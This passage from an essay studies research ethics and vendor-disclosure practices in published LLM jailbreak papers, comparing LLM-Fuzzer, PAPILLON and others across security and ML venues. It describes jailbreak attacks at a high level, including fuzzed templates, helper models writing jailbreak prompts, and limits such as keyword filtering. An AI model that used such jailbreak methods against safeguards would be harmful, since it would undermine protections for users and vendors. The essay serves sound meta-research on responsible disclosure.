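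This is also weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Two attacks can't represent four conferences, and both are early attacks that rely on human-written templates. AutoDAN also relies on such templates and failed against the defenses in the same way, so an attack's design seems to predict its robustness better than its venue does. A low score on new models also doesn't prove that the experiment was careless. Yu and colleagues could have measured their attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo perfectly even if it works poorly on GPT-4o.

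A proper comparison would need perhaps a dozen attacks from each group, matched by year and type. Every attack would be tested with the same requests, model versions, defenses and query limits, and people would read a sample of its supposed successes. The comparison would also have to include newer work such as PAPILLON and MetaBreak, which appeared after the security conferences had tightened their rules and are in none of these re-evaluations.

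## Whether the rules caused the differences

The attacks published at security conferences weren't clearly better tested than others, so only a few differences are left to explain. Papers at the four conferences mention disclosure to vendors more often than papers on language-processing security do. Since 2025, USENIX has also collected far more code and, until the 2027 edition, an ethics statement from every author. The argument that the rules caused these differences has four premises:

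1. Security conferences have different rules from ML and NLP venues.
2. Authors follow the rules in substance and not only in wording.
3. Following the rules changes the research or how authors release it.
4. The differences aren't simply due to different people submitting to different venues.

### Whether the rules differ enough

The written rules differ most clearly on disclosure, for which no ML or NLP venue is known to have set a deadline. But the rules also vary among security venues and among ML and NLP venues. NeurIPS made every author complete a checklist with ethics questions in 2025, while USENIX lets authors leave ethics out of their submissions for 2027. Papers at security conferences therefore don't all face the same rules, so the effect of publishing at one can't be measured as a single treatment.

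The variation in rules allows a rough test. If rules matter, papers should reflect the call for papers they answered. In 2024 they did to some extent, since CCS gave authors the least guidance on ethics and disclosure and its papers had the lowest rates of both. But a different mix of subjects could also explain those low rates.

Written principles also may not change behavior by themselves. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite a study by McNamara and co-authors, who found that the ACM and IEEE codes of ethics had no significant effect on professionals' decisions. A call for papers has more force than a code because reviewers can reject a paper for ignoring it, but reviewers don't apply it evenly. Sri Ramulu and colleagues also cite Soneji and co-authors, who noted randomness and subjectivity in reviewing at leading security conferences. The 24 people Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed strongly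 wanted research to be ethical, but they relied on different values and reached different decisions.

### Whether authors follow the rules in substance

PAPILLON shows how early a call for papers can affect a text. Gong, Li and colleagues published the first version, *Effective and Evasive Fuzz Testing-Driven Jailbreaking Attacks against LLMs*, in September 2024, almost eleven months before the conference. It already had a threat model, an ethics section and a promise to share code. The team wrote that it had followed "the conference's ethical guidelines", without naming the conference. A heading about compliance with "the Open Science Policy" points to USENIX, which introduced its policy for that edition. The team almost certainly wrote this version with a submission in mind, so the rules had shaped it before any reviewer could ask for changes.

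One paragraph in the paper by Gong and colleagues looks like a direct response to the rules. USENIX's ethics guidance covers the wellbeing of researchers, and the paragraph explains that team members knew they might see disturbing material, had access to support and used automated filters to limit their exposure. LLM-Fuzzer came out the year before USENIX first required an ethics section. It has one, but that section doesn't mention researchers' wellbeing, although Yu and colleagues labeled 7,700 responses by hand.

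The paragraph is still general enough that many jailbreak teams could have used it. The section omits how many queries were sent to commercial services and who read the responses. The disclosure statement is a little better, since Gong and colleagues report giving developers details of the flaws and suggested fixes, but it includes no company names, dates or replies.

The safeguards in these papers also have gaps. Gong and colleagues restricted access to their jailbreak prompts but printed the instructions their helper model follows to write such prompts. Yu and colleagues also restricted access to their generated templates, but an appendix to their 2023 preprint shows one that worked on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Bard.

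In the authors' defense, a research paper has to explain its method, and one example is much less useful to an attacker than a full collection. A thin ethics statement also doesn't prove that the authors gave ethics little thought, because, as Sri Ramulu and colleagues point out, ethics sections omit many of the discussions authors may have had. But if the published text leaves out the reasoning, it can't show that the rules improved the reasoning either. It shows only that authors supply the sections a conference asks for, which is a weaker claim than the second premise.

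### LLM-Fuzzer before and after review

LLM-Fuzzer's two versions allow a closer comparison, because the authors and the basic attack stayed the same while the paper went through review.

| | Preprint, September 2023 | USENIX paper, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | No separate section; black-box access | The same, with more emphasis on helping red teams |
| Ethics | Four precautions and an argument that the added harm is small | The same four precautions without that argument |
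| Disclosure | Companies behind the closed models, before publication | Companies behind the commercial models, before publication |
| Release | Public code, restricted templates | The same |
| Main test | 46 questions on which every human-written template failed against Llama 2 | 100 questions on which every one failed against Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Repeated runs | Single figures | Five runs, with standard deviations |

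The precautions in both versions are a content warning, a query to an ethics board, disclosure to vendors and restricted access to the templates. They were already in the preprint, in nearly the same wording, so the reviewers of the 2024 paper can't have been the reason for them.

The ethics section lost some of its reasoning between the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint, Yu and colleagues argued that their work added little harm because human-written templates were already so effective. For the main experiments in the published paper, they chose questions on which all those templates had failed, so the argument no longer applied. They removed it without adding another assessment of the harm.

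The experiments did improve between the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint, the best human-written template already worked on about 99% of the questions for ChatGPT, so the fuzzer had little room to do better. The harder questions in the published paper fixed that problem. Yu and colleagues also added MasterKey to the comparison and repeated each experiment, as software-fuzzing researchers recommend.

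Reviewers may have asked for some of these changes, and Yu and colleagues thank them for their suggestions. But the team also had eleven more months to work on the paper. The main experiments used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from January 2024, so the team must have run them after the preprint appeared. A team with a background in fuzzing might have added repeated runs without being asked.

The published paper also omits some useful material on the attack's limitations. In one version of the preprint, Yu and colleagues warn that a vendor may block a tester who sends queries too often. They add that the fuzzer leaves the harmful question unchanged, so a keyword filter could catch it, and that the generated templates often resemble one another. The limitations passage in the published paper covers only the judge's errors.

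A threat model should include the risk of being blocked, and the similarity between templates later made such attacks easy to filter in tests by Chu and colleagues. The passage may have been cut to save space, and nothing suggests that a reviewer asked for the cut. Still, review at a security conference didn't keep it in the paper, even though it had the most information about the attack's practical limits.

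PAPILLON changed in similar ways between its first version and the published one. Gong and colleagues tested it against three defenses in the first version and four in the published one. They first promised to share code and non-sensitive data, and later added scripts and configuration files. In both versions, the threat model makes the same assumptions and mentions a limited query budget without giving a figure, although the experiments in the first version allowed 100 queries by default.

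These comparisons can detect changes made during review, but not changes authors made beforehand because they had read the call for papers. PAPILLON's first version already reflected the rules, so comparing it with the published paper will understate their effect. The same may be true of LLM-Fuzzer, since USENIX already recommended discussing ethics where relevant, though the preprint doesn't mention any conference's requirements.

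### USENIX with and without a requirement

When USENIX made sharing artifacts the default in 2025, the number of "available" badges nearly tripled. Part of that rise came from the way USENIX counted artifacts, but the requirement evidently also led many authors to submit files for a check they would otherwise have skipped. This is the best evidence that a rule changed what researchers did. The rule probably worked because a committee can easily check whether a file is in an archive.

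The ethics requirement is harder to assess. In 2024, when discussing ethics was optional, about 28% of USENIX papers contained ethics-related terms, according to a keyword search. Once the conference refused papers without an ethics section, the share with one had to approach 100%, whether or not researchers planned their experiments differently.

The 2027 edition should be more informative because authors can leave the appendix out again. If being required to write one for two years created a habit, most teams with risky studies will still include it. If authors were only complying, the share who include it should fall back toward its 2024 level. Nobody can make the comparison yet, because USENIX scheduled its first decisions for December 3, 2026, and plans to publish the accepted papers after the final versions are due on January 14, 2027.

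The count must allow for resubmissions. Authors can submit papers that USENIX rejected for 2026, and those already have an ethics appendix, which would make the habit of including one look stronger than it is. The page limit could have the opposite effect. A submission can have unlimited appendices, but an accepted paper must fit into 20 pages, including appendices and references, so some authors may cut an optional ethics appendix to make room.

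The open-science appendix is still compulsory, so it could serve as a control. If ethics appendices become rarer or less detailed while open-science appendices stay the same, the change in the ethics rule is a more likely cause than a general loss of interest in such statements. It would help to count study-specific details, such as query totals or vendors' replies, as well as appendices. Reviewers can still ask about ethics, so the 2027 edition doesn't fully test the effect of having no rule.

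### Whether the authors differ

Differences between venues could also come from the people who submit to them. Three researchers at CISPA, a German center for information security, worked on both "Do Anything Now" for CCS and *JailbreakRadar* for ACL. If a venue's rules determined how carefully they worked, the ACL paper should look less careful than the CCS paper.

Chu and colleagues published at a venue without the security conferences' detailed rules, but they still made an ethical decision that changed their experiment. They left out questions about child endangerment, which some earlier datasets included, because they considered the subject strictly off limits. Two people checked that every forbidden question violated its policy category. The researchers also compared their automated judge with human labels, and they counted each change to a prompt as one step so that most of the automated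 attacks had comparable budgets. Some of their question-writing method came from "Do Anything Now", so they carried their practices from one paper to the next.

The two papers differ in more than their venue. "Do Anything Now" studies prompts that people were sharing online, while *JailbreakRadar* mostly tests attacks that other researchers had already published. Vendors had less need of a private warning about published attacks, so disclosure would be a poor basis for comparing the papers. The researchers may also have learned their habits from years of submitting to security conferences. If so, the rules would have influenced their work at ACL too, and comparing the two venues would miss that effect.

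Training could produce the same pattern without any rule. Students in security laboratories see colleagues report flaws to vendors and learn to do the same. That could explain why "Do Anything Now" reports a disclosure that the CCS call hadn't asked for. Students probably don't learn the custom mainly from formal courses, since Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite studies that found ethics education for security students lacking. If laboratories pass on the custom, security researchers would probably disclose more often than other researchers, wherever they publish.

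**The choice of target** affects disclosure because researchers can report a flaw only if someone is responsible for the model. Yu and colleagues attacked both commercial and open-weight models with LLM-Fuzzer, but report telling only the companies behind the commercial ones. Many of the language-processing papers in the earlier survey used older public models or models the researchers had trained themselves, so a lower disclosure rate is partly to be expected.

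Security conferences ask for relevance to real systems, which may lead researchers to choose commercial products. If so, comparing only papers about such products would hide part of the rules' effect. A better study would report the share of papers in each group that attack commercial products and the share of those that disclose.

**Career incentives** probably explain less. The China Computer Federation, a professional association, grades conferences from A to C, and many Chinese universities use its list when they assess researchers. The 2022 edition gave an A to all four security conferences, but also to NeurIPS, ICML and ACL, so researchers who want an A can choose either group, and the list gives them no reason to disclose more at one than at the other. The list does make a desk rejection more damaging, so it may encourage authors to include every required section without making them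 think harder about the contents. No evidence connects this incentive to PAPILLON or any other case paper.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and co-authors, which looked mainly at the Chinese security community and found that discussions of ethics increased over several years. Conferences were tightening their rules over much of the same period, so the rules may have contributed to the increase. But publicity about the "hypocrite commits" scandal could have influenced both authors and rule-makers.

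Borrowing between fields is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. The LLM-Fuzzer preprint, by Yu and colleagues, cites two jailbreak papers from July 2023, by Zou and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues. Both teams had told vendors before publishing, and neither paper appeared at a security conference. Yu and colleagues released their preprint two months later and could have picked up the practice of telling vendors from these papers. Methods also move in the other direction. Goel and colleagues, for example, adapted LLM-Fuzzer for a paper at NAACL. Researchers who read and reuse each other's work this quickly will develop common habits, whatever the calls for papers require.

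The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. Training and choice of target could explain much of the gap in disclosure, and borrowing could explain why individual jailbreak papers from both groups look similar. The rules may have reinforced a custom that security researchers already had, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

### Attacks that are public before review

Preprints limit what a conference can achieve with rules it enforces only at review. LLM-Fuzzer and PAPILLON had both been public for almost eleven months when USENIX published them. Gong and colleagues had also put PAPILLON's code in a public archive by January 2025. USENIX could have refused to publish either paper, but it couldn't have withdrawn the attacks from the public.

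The 2027 rules still allow an attack to become public before reviewers can check whether the vendor was told. USENIX lets authors post preprints during review and reveal vulnerabilities "to vendors or the public". If a team posted its paper on August 25, 2026, the first submission deadline, the attack would be public for 72 days before authors could begin answering reviewers' questions and for 100 days before the committee was due to announce its decision. If a reviewer then noticed that nobody had told the vendor, it would be too late to warn the vendor before attackers could read the paper.

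USENIX has good reasons to allow preprints. Review takes months, a rejected paper may need several rounds, and other researchers can use or correct a preprint in the meantime. A ban would also have little effect on attacks that authors never submit to a security conference.

The rules can still influence research before review, because a team that hopes to publish at USENIX has to consider disclosure before it submits. PAPILLON's first version, from September 2024, included a disclosure statement. For a team like that, a strict rule may protect vendors even though reviewers enforce it too late. It doesn't influence people who post a jailbreak online and don't care whether a conference accepts it.

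Conferences could give researchers more reason to warn vendors early by asking how many days passed between the first report to a vendor and the first public version of the paper. The disclosure statements for LLM-Fuzzer and PAPILLON place the vendor's warning before publication or soon after discovery, but give no dates. A number of days would let reviewers distinguish a three-month warning from one sent the night before, without revealing the authors' names during anonymous review. The question would come too late to change how that attack was disclosed, but the next team would know to expect it.
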